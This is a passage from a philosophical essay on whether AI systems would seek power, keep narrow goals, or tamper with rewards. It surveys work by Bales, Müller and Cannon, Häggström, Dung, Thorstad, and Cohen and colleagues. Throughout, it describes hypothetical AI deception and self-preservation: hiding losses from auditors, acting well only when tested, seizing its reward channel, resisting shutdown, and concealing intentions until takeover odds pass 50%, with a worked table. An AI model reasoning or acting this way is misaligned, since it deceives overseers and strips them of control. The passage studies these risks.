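If access matters more than intelligence, we should also worry about unremarkable systems in important positions, since they too could end up in control of resources. A mediocre program that approves loans for half the banks in a country has more power over people's lives than a brilliant one that can only print text. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about limiting access.

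### When an AI gains power, do people lose it?

Bales points out that even if the earner becomes enormously rich, this alone doesn't show that people have lost power, because "power" has two meanings. *Power-to* is the capacity to do many things, and *power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains power-to through the money she makes, and the patients gain it by getting their health back. The argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, so we can't infer from it alone that people will have less power.

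Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power:

- **Domination:** an AI has illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

These don't always happen together. If the earner employs a million people on good wages, it needn't incapacitate anybody, and its employees may live better than before. It is harder to say whether it dominates them. Bales thinks that power over people is still domination if they benefit only as a side effect, as they would with the earner. On another view, such power is acceptable as long as they benefit from it. People could also be disenfranchised and still live comfortably. In Bales's most extreme example, they keep the Earth and live well on it while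 AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

He doubts that an AI would always choose force. Nations often trade for what they could try to seize, because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. People attacked by an AI might shut it down or ally with other AI systems against it. An AI may also want to rule people only if its abilities fall within a middle range. A less able AI couldn't rule them, and a more able one would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human anger. Bales notes that a lopsided system could also be in this middle range if it were strong enough to seize power but still needed people for other things. The earner badly needs lawyers and engineers, so it has a reason to keep them alive and, while it remains vulnerable, to pay them.

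However, people can lose resources to an AI that has no interest in ruling them. If the earner outbids everyone for a limited supply of computers, the hospital goes without, even though the auction was legal. Bales thinks this threatens people's ability to live good lives mainly when an AI has what he calls a broadly scoped goal, which is much like an open-ended one. The earner has such a goal if it wants as much money as possible for as long as possible. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and have broadly scoped goals, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

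### A dangerous tool and a competitor

Many of the abilities in Bostrom's table are dangerous even in a system that doesn't compete with anyone. For example, a program with no plans might find flaws in payment software, print a list of them and then stop. A criminal gang could use the list to rob thousands of shops, but the gang would choose the victims, hide the money and decide how to react to the banks' response. The shops would lose resources to the gang rather than to the program, and the police could end the robberies by arresting the gang.

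Another system might find the same flaws and use them to pay for its own servers. It would open a new account whenever a bank closed one, and it would already be running somewhere else when its owner tried to switch it off. This system would compete for control in its own right. Arresting the owner would not be enough, because the owner would no longer decide what happens to the money.

A precaution against one of these two dangers can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training an advanced AI to do what its users want makes it less likely to take over, but may make it more useful to people who want to take over themselves. The program that prints the list is dangerous partly because it so reliably does what its user asks.

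A tool also doesn't need the abilities that its user can supply. An ambitious owner who knew the law and had friends in government would make up for most of the earner's weaknesses, and together they might take control of resources that neither could have taken alone. The owner has control as long as he can change the earner's instructions or shut it down, but he could lose it even if the earner never escapes. If the earner pays his debts, employs his friends and has never lost him money, he may eventually be afraid to overrule it, even though he still has the legal right to.

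## Would a system that understands this much keep a narrow goal?

An owner who no longer dares to overrule a profitable AI might hope that it will come to value things other than money. To win a long contest, the system has to predict what judges, doctors and regulators will do, so it will learn a lot about what people value. If this led it to reconsider its own goal, the systems best able to take the hospital's computers might be the least likely to try.

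Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for AI catastrophe leaves out this possibility because it uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

### A dilemma about intelligence

They reduce the standard case to two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is, as they phrase it, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

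Müller and Cannon accept both premises if we interpret them charitably. The singularity claim is plausible for general intelligence, since Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, since a search for the best means can serve any goal. But because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, they don't jointly support a conclusion. General intelligence may well include instrumental intelligence, but then the orthogonality thesis would hold only for that part of it.

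We could repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. A system with general intelligence could presumably examine its goals as people do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could ask whether this was worth doing and give it up. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that intelligent agents can't or wouldn't reflect on their goals, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revised ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

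The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises, but then it is hard to see why the system would escape control. DeepMind's program AlphaGo plays Go better than any person and threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. Philosophers call the difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a situation the frame problem. AlphaGo's designers solved it for the program by giving it a board and some rules. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it steps outside that frame and starts to consider electricity and money. Müller and Cannon consider the ability to step outside a frame an important feature of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child can decide that the child should win, or that something else matters more than the game.

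They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders, and his problem of fighting and surviving stays roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is. As the battle changes, she decides which hill or bridge matters now, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, an AI that could defeat humanity would have to think like the general, and they ask why a mind that can redefine its problem so freely would never question its final goal.

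They illustrate the difficulty with an imagined, vastly improved Go program, "AlphaGo+++", and list the thoughts that the standard case seems to allow the program and those it seems to rule out. The table pairs some of these thoughts.

| Thoughts it is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
|---|---|
| I can rob a bank and bribe my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery |
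| I can't win if I am switched off | Some things are more important than my winning |
| Dominating the world improves my chances | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal |

Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why the program would reach all the thoughts on the left but none on the right. They suspect that notions of intelligence form a continuum, from strictly instrumental intelligence to intelligence that can consider any goal. They also suspect that no intelligence on this continuum is both general enough to threaten humanity and unable to consider ethics.

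They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they allow that they may have missed one. They also concede that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. This concession matters for the hospital because a system could take its computers with only Sotala's "crucial capabilities", and might never consider ethics.

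### Judging a new goal by the old one

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, defends the standard case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no reason to distinguish a second kind.

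Häggström considers the four defences in turn. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any thinking that people can. It could not revise its goals and then fail to act on them, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. Häggström leaves open whether it would often reflect on its final goal, which may depend on its design. The remaining possibility is that it would reflect on its final goal and still not revise it.

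If a paperclip maximizer asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard for comparing the two. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges each by how many paperclips would result. Keeping its current goal usually leads to more paperclips, so it usually keeps that goal. People who study AI risk call this tendency goal integrity or goal preservation, and they count it among the instrumental goals that most agents would share.

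The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

He also describes a case in which a true paperclip maximizer would change its goal. A still more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the machine, reads its code and gives it an ultimatum. If it refuses to adopt the captor's goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, and maintain it. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. (An agent using functional decision theory, which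 its inventors designed partly to resist blackmail, would apparently refuse.)

The ultimatum shows that a goal can change through purely instrumental reasoning, but it offers people little practical help. They would need to read the system's goal, have enough power to threaten the system, and be credible enough for it to believe their promise. People in that position might be able to switch the system off instead.

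Häggström distinguishes two kinds of accessibility to deal with the two lists of thoughts. A thought is weakly accessible if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is. Everything on the right of the table is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. The same is not true of strong accessibility, because greater intelligence makes false conclusions harder to reach. For example, a very intelligent system is less likely than a gullible one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

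He then claims that "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for the Go program, because "negative utility" there means fewer wins at Go. This is the weakest step in his reply. Someone who understands an English sentence can't replace its meaning with one that suits her own goals, and a system that understood people would know what they meant. His other answer is better. If the sentence means that killing everyone would reduce the world's total pleasure minus its suffering, the program could work out that this is true and still disregard it, because its goal concerns only Go.

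### Does thinking about means lead to thinking about ends?

The excluded thoughts are of different kinds. One is that world domination may cause suffering. This is largely a prediction, and a program trying to dominate the world would need to make it, because people who suffer tend to resist. Another is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which could be useful advice, since a system that works against itself wastes effort. The original list also includes the thought that stabbing someone hurts them and that one should therefore avoid it. Any competent system would know that stabbing hurts people, but it would have a reason to hold back only if it already cared about the victim or about some consequence of the stabbing.

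So the bank-balance system can draw a principled line by asking whether each new consideration affects the balance. Electricity, court orders and the judge's sense of fairness all do, however far they are from its original task, but the bare claim that some goals are better than others doesn't, unless believing it would somehow make money. The system can consider that claim, but it needs a further reason to act on it.

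The general also fits this pattern. She constantly redefines her problem, but always to win the war, and in the comparison she never asks whether the war is just. Many able commanders have served terrible causes. The adult who lets the child win does give up on winning, but probably because she cared more about the child's happiness from the start.

A theoretical agent called AIXI is a sharper example of the same point. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* cites it as an example of a superintelligent agent that could have essentially any goal. It would consider whatever helped it to predict its rewards, so it isn't confined to a fixed frame as AlphaGo is. Müller and Cannon say that such systems can't revise their reward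 functions. They could object that AIXI therefore isn't generally intelligent in their sense, but that wouldn't protect people if AIXI could win a contest against them without that kind of intelligence. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so it is evidence about which agents are conceivable, not about which ones companies will build.

One reply to Müller and Cannon is that a system could be skilled at moving between frames without being philosophically mature. A brilliant lawyer can look at a case from every side and use what she learns to defend the same client. An AI might defend its own goal in the same way, looking for flaws only in the arguments against it. Reflection could also lead different systems to different goals. A chess player who wants to win and one who wants to lose every piece need much the same understanding of the board, and a better grasp of the rules wouldn't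 make their aims more alike.

Häggström's reply also has a gap, because it assumes a machine with one perfectly clear final goal. "Increase the company's bank balance" is much less clear. If prices double, has a balance that rose by 50% really gone up? If the company merges with another one, whose balance counts? The system may not be able to settle these questions by picking the reading that produces the higher balance, because they are about what to count. It would have to interpret its goal, and what it knows about companies and the people who gave the instruction could shape that interpretation. Understanding the world could therefore change a vague goal in a way it couldn't change a precise one. The new version might be better for the hospital, or it might only be a better definition of wealth.

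Even if reflection would eventually improve the system's goal, the hospital could lose its computers long before then.

### Must a rational agent protect its goal?

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a separate objection to goal preservation in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent can abandon its goal without making an instrumental mistake. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But once the agent has dropped the goal, it no longer has any reason to take the means to it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

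A critic in the online discussion of the paper simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. She doesn't press it, paints all day, and on the second day no longer wants to continue. According to the paper, she was never irrational. The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and could only get one by keeping the goal.

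Who is right depends on how the agent scores the future. Suppose a machine will make 1,000 paperclips a year for ten years if it keeps its goal. It could instead rewrite itself to want pebbles, and a million of them are already lying in the yard. Each object the machine wants counts for one point.

| How the machine scores the future | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to pebbles | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
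| By the goal it has today | 10,000 | 0 | Keep |
| By whatever goal it will have then | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Switch |

Häggström assumes the first method. Another participant in the discussion of the paper says that Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier concluded that agents which use their current goal to evaluate the future will resist changes to that goal. A machine using the second method would welcome an easy goal, and could stop competing with anyone once it had one. Southan and colleagues think an agent may treat the failure of a goal as irrelevant to a future in which it will no longer have that goal, but they don't commit themselves to the second method.

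If they are right, we can't tell from a system's rationality alone whether it will protect its goal. They acknowledge that there could be other reasons to expect it to. One participant in the discussion thinks developers will probably build systems that judge future outcomes by their present goals, because people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. An owner who asks for a higher balance in five years also needs a system that will still be pursuing that goal in year four.

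The objection gives the hospital less protection than it seems to. A system whose goal drifted, say from maximizing money to maximizing electricity, would still have a use for the computers. Müller and Cannon's hope requires goals to change for the better, and for good reasons.

### Can a moral belief move a system that doesn't care?

Suppose the bank-balance system concludes that it would be wrong to take the hospital's computers. Immanuel Kant held that greater rationality brings better insight into what is moral and stronger motivation to do it. If he was right, a sufficiently rational system would then have a motive to leave the computers alone. David Hume thought that a belief can't produce action without a desire. On his view, the system could be certain that taking the computers was wrong and still take them, if it had no desire to avoid doing wrong.

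The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view more easily, and Armstrong calls it a narrower relative of Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. In a passage quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*, he allows that some moral facts might motivate anyone who fully understood them. An agent could still excel at prediction and planning while lacking some other part of full rationality.

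According to Häggström, moral insight would stop the paperclip maximizer only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and anyone who knew it would act on it. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that it would defeat most of his reasoning. In particular, his answer to Lindenfors assumed that a machine could have a stable goal of maximizing paperclips, which a defender of the Tall Order would deny.

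Armstrong suggested picturing every possible goal as a point on a map, where a system's goal may move around as the system reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but at only one point if the Tall Order holds. There could also be a moderate number of points where it could settle, in which case developers would have to start the system near a good one.

The one goal such a system would settle on might not be good for people. If the true morality were to maximize pleasure, a system that followed it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discusses this case and proposes a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon also grant that a superintelligent being might find some arguments for human extinction, though they don't advocate extinction themselves.

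In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung doubts that even a strong link between moral judgement and motivation would help. The paper examines moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. At most 41% could therefore have favoured both, and the true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, believers in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism. Many internalists also limit the claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

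His main objection is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on our duties and feel no inclination to fulfil any of them. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that he really judges that he has duties. They say he uses the words without fully meaning them, and they would say the same of an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone. This resembles Searle's point about malice, and it would do no more to protect the hospital.

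Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that an AI could have moral insight without being motivated by it, but they treat this as an extra assumption that would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. Dung thinks the thesis always allowed for this possibility. On his reading, the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still have no interest in doing it.

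This reading seems right, but it has to account for the fact that people sometimes change what they live for. Dung suggests that a person's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by thinking. Hunger strikers show that other concerns can outweigh such a drive, but they still feel hungry. Dung also suggests that training may set an AI's final goals by a process that has little to do with its reasoning, even if human goals develop differently.

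### Do better minds have better goals in practice?

Even if a brilliant system with a terrible goal is possible, intelligence and good goals might usually go together. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes Aaronson's objection that anyone who accepts what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. But education might improve people by showing them how their actions affect others they were already disposed to care about. If so, we could infer little from its effect on people about a machine without that disposition.

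The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may have a common root. Dung notes that Railton draws partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If Railton is right, developers might be unable to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems. In that case, a ruthless system would still be possible, but it would tend to lose to a decent one.

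Dung replies that critics of orthogonality have to show that certain abilities can't exist or be learned without certain goals. He thinks current training methods suggest otherwise. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward, and training makes the system better at getting it. The reward can be almost anything, as long as it isn't too rare to learn from. Some game-playing systems became skilled at moving in circles indefinitely because this collected points, although it made no sense as a way to play.

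However, a video game requires only a small part of what a contest with people would require. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks regardless of which reward we used to train it. If it couldn't, the skills needed to take control of resources might limit which goals a system could have.

### What language models understand

Thorstad doubts that AI would have catastrophically wrong goals, partly because language models already show moral understanding. He starts from Russell's example, in which people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone on Earth tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. He agrees that such disasters are easy to imagine if programmers must write the goal as a simple formula, but he doesn't see why a superintelligence would need its instructions in such a primitive form.

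To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving all living people tumours, it refused and explained that the point was to reduce suffering and save lives. He also asked about a game in which players use keys to open chests. A simple agent trained on a similar game in an experiment had started to collect keys and ignore the chests. GPT-4o recognized that doing so would defeat the purpose of the game.

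Thorstad builds on *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. A language agent is a program that works on its own by repeatedly calling a language model, for example to make a plan, carry out a step and update the plan. It stores its goals as ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this makes it easier to specify goals correctly, to keep the system pursuing the intended goals in new situations and to see what it is trying to do.

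If the bank-balance system is a language agent, its goal is a sentence rather than a fixed formula, and the model that interprets the sentence also chooses the actions. Its understanding of what the owners meant can then affect what it pursues as well as how. This design undermines an old worry that a powerful machine would follow an instruction to the letter because it lacked the common sense to know better.

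The standard reply is that a system can know what people meant without acting on it, as with the con artist who preys on widowers. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement, and Dung counts commercial models among the systems whose rewards may shape their goals. Rewarding a system for reporting a higher balance may teach it to hide losses, even though it can still explain why hiding them is wrong.

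Thorstad's conversations can't settle this question, because they record what a model says about an imagined case and don't test a system that really has a single aim. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it immediately cited other aims, such as preventing suffering. The most likely explanation is that its training had already given it a tendency to respond this way, which his one-sentence instruction didn't remove. That reflects well on GPT-4o's training, but it doesn't show that understanding alone protects a system from a bad goal.

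Better evidence would come from comparing what a system says with what it does. Researchers could ask one copy of the bank-balance system whether its owners would want it to hide a trading loss from the auditors. They could give other copies realistic accounts in which hiding the loss raises the balance and nobody seems to be watching.

| What the system says about the owners | What it does | Likely explanation |
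|---|---|---|
| They would object | Reports the loss | It understands them and acts on it |
| They would object | Hides the loss | It understands them but doesn't act on it |
| They wouldn't mind | Hides the loss | It misunderstands them |
| They wouldn't mind | Reports the loss | Something else, such as habit, restrains it |

Suppose the system hid the loss in 200 of 1,000 runs. If the copies questioned about those same accounts nearly always said the owners would object, a better grasp of human values would probably not fix the problem. If they mostly said the owners wouldn't mind, it might. The researchers would need to make the accounts convincing, because a system that recognized a test could behave well only during the test. Incidents with real agents are also relevant, but we often can't tell from an incident report whether the agent knew people would object.

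The comparison would be more informative across several models that had the same reward training but differed in how well they understood people. If the models that gave better answers also hid fewer losses, that would support Thorstad's argument, whereas hiding at least as many would support the standard reply.

Researchers could also test Railton's idea by rewarding a model for hiding losses and watching what happened to its other abilities. If the model hid losses ruthlessly and still predicted the behavior of judges and customers as well as before, the narrow goal would not have impaired it. If its predictions got worse, a system with such a goal would be at a disadvantage in a contest with people.

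## Does success require philosophical reasoning?

A system that never questions its goal might still need philosophy to pursue it. The bank-balance system doesn't need a theory of justice, but it could lose money if it was confused about what it is, what its goal refers to, how to respond to threats, or whether a number on a screen is wealth. Researchers have worked on all four problems but have no general solution to any. How much this matters in a contest depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the system and whether a rule of thumb would be enough.

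### An agent that thinks it is outside the world

Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, the theoretical agent mentioned in the last section, as an ideal standard for general intelligence. AIXI considers computer programs that could be producing its observations and rewards. At each step, it discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. For each possible action, AIXI calculates a weighted average of the total reward the remaining programs predict, assuming it also chooses the best action at every later step. It takes the action with the highest average, sees what happens and starts again.

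The programs represent the environment and receive AIXI's actions from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. AIXI couldn't include itself among the programs, because no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation.

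This could be a serious mistake in a real system. Suppose someone offers the bank-balance system an excellent price for the servers it runs on. If the system assumes it will still be choosing actions after the sale, the sale looks like pure profit.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes what a theory of real agents would have to account for. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, a robot inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can alter herself, and there may be copies of her elsewhere. Her model of the world includes her own decision.

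That last feature can lead an agent to choose the worse option. Suppose an agent wants as much money as possible and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 pays more. If it proves the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing", it takes the $5. This makes the statement true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first half is false. Löb's theorem, a result about what a logical system can prove about its own proofs, implies that the agent will find this proof if it searches for long enough, and further thought doesn't correct the error.

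The mistake costs $5 here and could cost far more in a larger decision. People take the $10 without trouble, although nobody can fully explain how. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the choice seems easy when we think only about the external consequences of each option. They worry that developers who lack the right basic concepts will build powerful systems they don't understand, but they don't predict that real machines will fail at such problems. In a footnote, they add that evolution built human brains without "understanding" any of this.

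The bank-balance system could probably protect itself with a crude rule, such as "treat these servers as property you can't replace". It would still have to predict what might shut them down, such as an unpaid electricity bill, but that is ordinary forecasting. The rule would be less useful if copies of the system were running elsewhere, because the system would have to decide whether losing one copy mattered.

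Theorists have solved parts of the formal problem. Wyeth and Hutter examine a simple repair, in which the agent uses the same programs to predict its own actions and the rest of the world. They prove that a malicious choice of actions could prevent this agent from learning an environment that only repeats each action back to it. Adjusting the agent's probabilities to always add up to one lets it learn any environment without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the unadjusted agent would ever choose those actions itself.

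Wyeth and Hutter are more enthusiastic about a version of AIXI that uses "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about machines as powerful as the agent and give random answers where a definite one would create a paradox. This agent can reason about itself and equally powerful agents. But it still needs unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would deal with improving itself.

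### A goal stated in terms of a discarded theory

A system may also discover that its best theory of the world doesn't include the thing it was told to pursue. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of which things exist and what states they can be in. He gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its goal no longer specifies what to keep constant.

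De Blanc proposes translating the goal by finding the closest match between the old model and the new one. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five squares. De Blanc's program searched for the translation that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. The best translation matched the two right-hand ends almost perfectly and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc and too slow for large models.

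The bank-balance system could face a similar problem if its country replaced the currency with a new one worth twice as much. A balance of 10 million would become 5 million but buy what it did before. A system that counted units might spend money fighting the reform, or convert everything into whichever currency had the smallest unit. It would pay fees and take on exchange-rate risk without getting any closer to the hospital's computers. It could avoid this by following the simple rule of counting what its money will buy.

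People have been through much larger changes without a general method. When physicists replaced their theory of matter, people still wanted warm houses. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the things people value are part of high-level models, which contain objects like tables and chairs, so a new theory of atoms leaves those values intact. They don't know what would happen if the high-level models changed radically too. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith suggests that there may be no true answer about whether some of our concepts still apply after such a change. Whether they apply may depend partly on whether we are disposed to keep using them.

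A bad translation would not help the hospital much, because the system would probably still have a use for computers, as it would with the drifting goal in the last section.

### Threats and predictions

Suppose a hacker steals a company's records and demands $100,000 not to do $1 million of damage. Once the hacker has made the threat, paying is cheaper than refusing. But if the company gets a reputation for paying, other hackers will try the same thing, and ten payments would cost as much as the damage. The usual rule of thumb is never to pay, and it can work well if potential blackmailers know about it.

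The problem is harder when the blackmailer can predict the victim's response without relying on its reputation. AI systems may be especially vulnerable because somebody with a copy of the system can show the copy the threat and see what it does. Suppose the hacker threatens every system that would pay, but has only a probability *q* of threatening a system that would refuse, perhaps by misjudging it.

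| Policy | Chance of a threat | Loss if threatened | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Never pay | *q* | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |

Refusing is the better policy if *q* is below 10%. But once a threat arrives, a system that considers only the consequences of its present choice will still pay, because refusing would cost it another $900,000. The hacker can predict this, so the system's intention to refuse won't protect it.

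One proposed solution is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai published in 2009. It recommends doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows she does this, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say 50%, and she loses 25 cents every time. To get the better average, she has to keep a low card hidden even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

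A buyer that reveals its budget only when the budget is small has the same problem, since the seller will learn that silence means a large budget. Many organizations avoid this by never commenting on their budgets, a rule of thumb that requires no decision theory. The bank-balance system could similarly handle blackmail by giving control of its payments to a simple program that can't pay ransoms, as long as the hacker knew about this.

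If others can predict what a system will do later, their predictions can also affect the deals it can get now. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if she thought she could get away with it. If the hospital could inspect the bank-balance system this closely, it would refuse any contract that the system planned to break.

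Philosophers haven't settled what to choose in Newcomb's problem, where a very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and a visible $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the box if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Some philosophers would take both because the contents can no longer change, while others would take only the closed box because people who do so usually become millionaires. In *Can AI do philosophy*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that getting the right answer never made anyone more likely to pass on their genes.

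Updateless decision theory recommends taking only the box, but Demski and Garrabrant think the theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, which no real agent can do. Of the four problems, this one seems the most likely to make an AI lose resources that a person would not lose. Our ancestors rarely met anyone who could predict them almost perfectly, whereas an AI might have to deal with its own developers or with a rival AI that had studied its code.

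### Wealth, or a number that stands for it

The bank-balance system learns about the company's money from a number on its screen. If it cares only about that number, it could change what the screen shows. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this possibility by comparing four versions of AIXI, each with access to an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

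| What the agent wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| High rewards | Gives itself the maximum reward |
| Evidence that it has reached a goal | Fakes the evidence |
| To predict its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
| To learn as much as possible | Avoids using it consistently, because it would learn less |

The agent that wants rewards doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to try using it. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the agent expects an average of *r* if it has a box but doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will use the box once it thinks the probability of having one exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, it will start by the time it is more than two-thirds sure.

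A reward-maximizer might be harmless when nothing threatens it, because it can give itself everything it wants without taking anything from anyone. Ring and Orseau first consider that case, then one in which something in the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The agent can collect its maximum reward only while its program survives. They show for a simple case that the best reward-maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, and they argue that the result holds more widely. They compare the agent to a drug addict, but unlike a human addict, it can still reason and keep watching the outside world.

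*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why an agent might start to tamper with its reward. People might reward the agent to show that they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent can't tell from its observations whether to pursue whatever satisfied them or the arrival of the reward itself, because the two have always occurred together. It therefore has a reason to take over the process that delivers the reward.

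It would then have a reason to protect that process from accidents and from people, who might switch it off. More energy and more guards could always make the signal slightly safer, just as Bostrom's machine could always check its 32 paperclips again. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. Cohen asks whether researchers could design agents to which the assumptions don't apply.

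*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that if people would shut the agent down for tampering, it would have a reason to hide its intentions until it had enough power to stop them. It could appear to work normally for years.

Whether the system would try to take control depends on its chance of success and how far ahead it plans. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 points a day, tampering earns 1, and the system counts points over the next 100 years, or about 36,500 days. For simplicity, assume it can try to take control immediately and gets nothing if it fails.

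| Plan | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Work honestly for a century | 18,250 |
| Tamper openly and be shut down after ten days | 10 |
| Try to take control first, with a 30% chance of success | 10,950 |
| Try to take control first, with an 80% chance of success | 29,200 |

The system should work honestly until its chance of success exceeds 50%, or 90% if honest work gave it 0.9 points a day. A system that maximized only its points over the next five days would tamper at once, since it would get 5 points instead of 2.5, and its owners would soon find out. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness as a possible remedy, along with their concerns about it.

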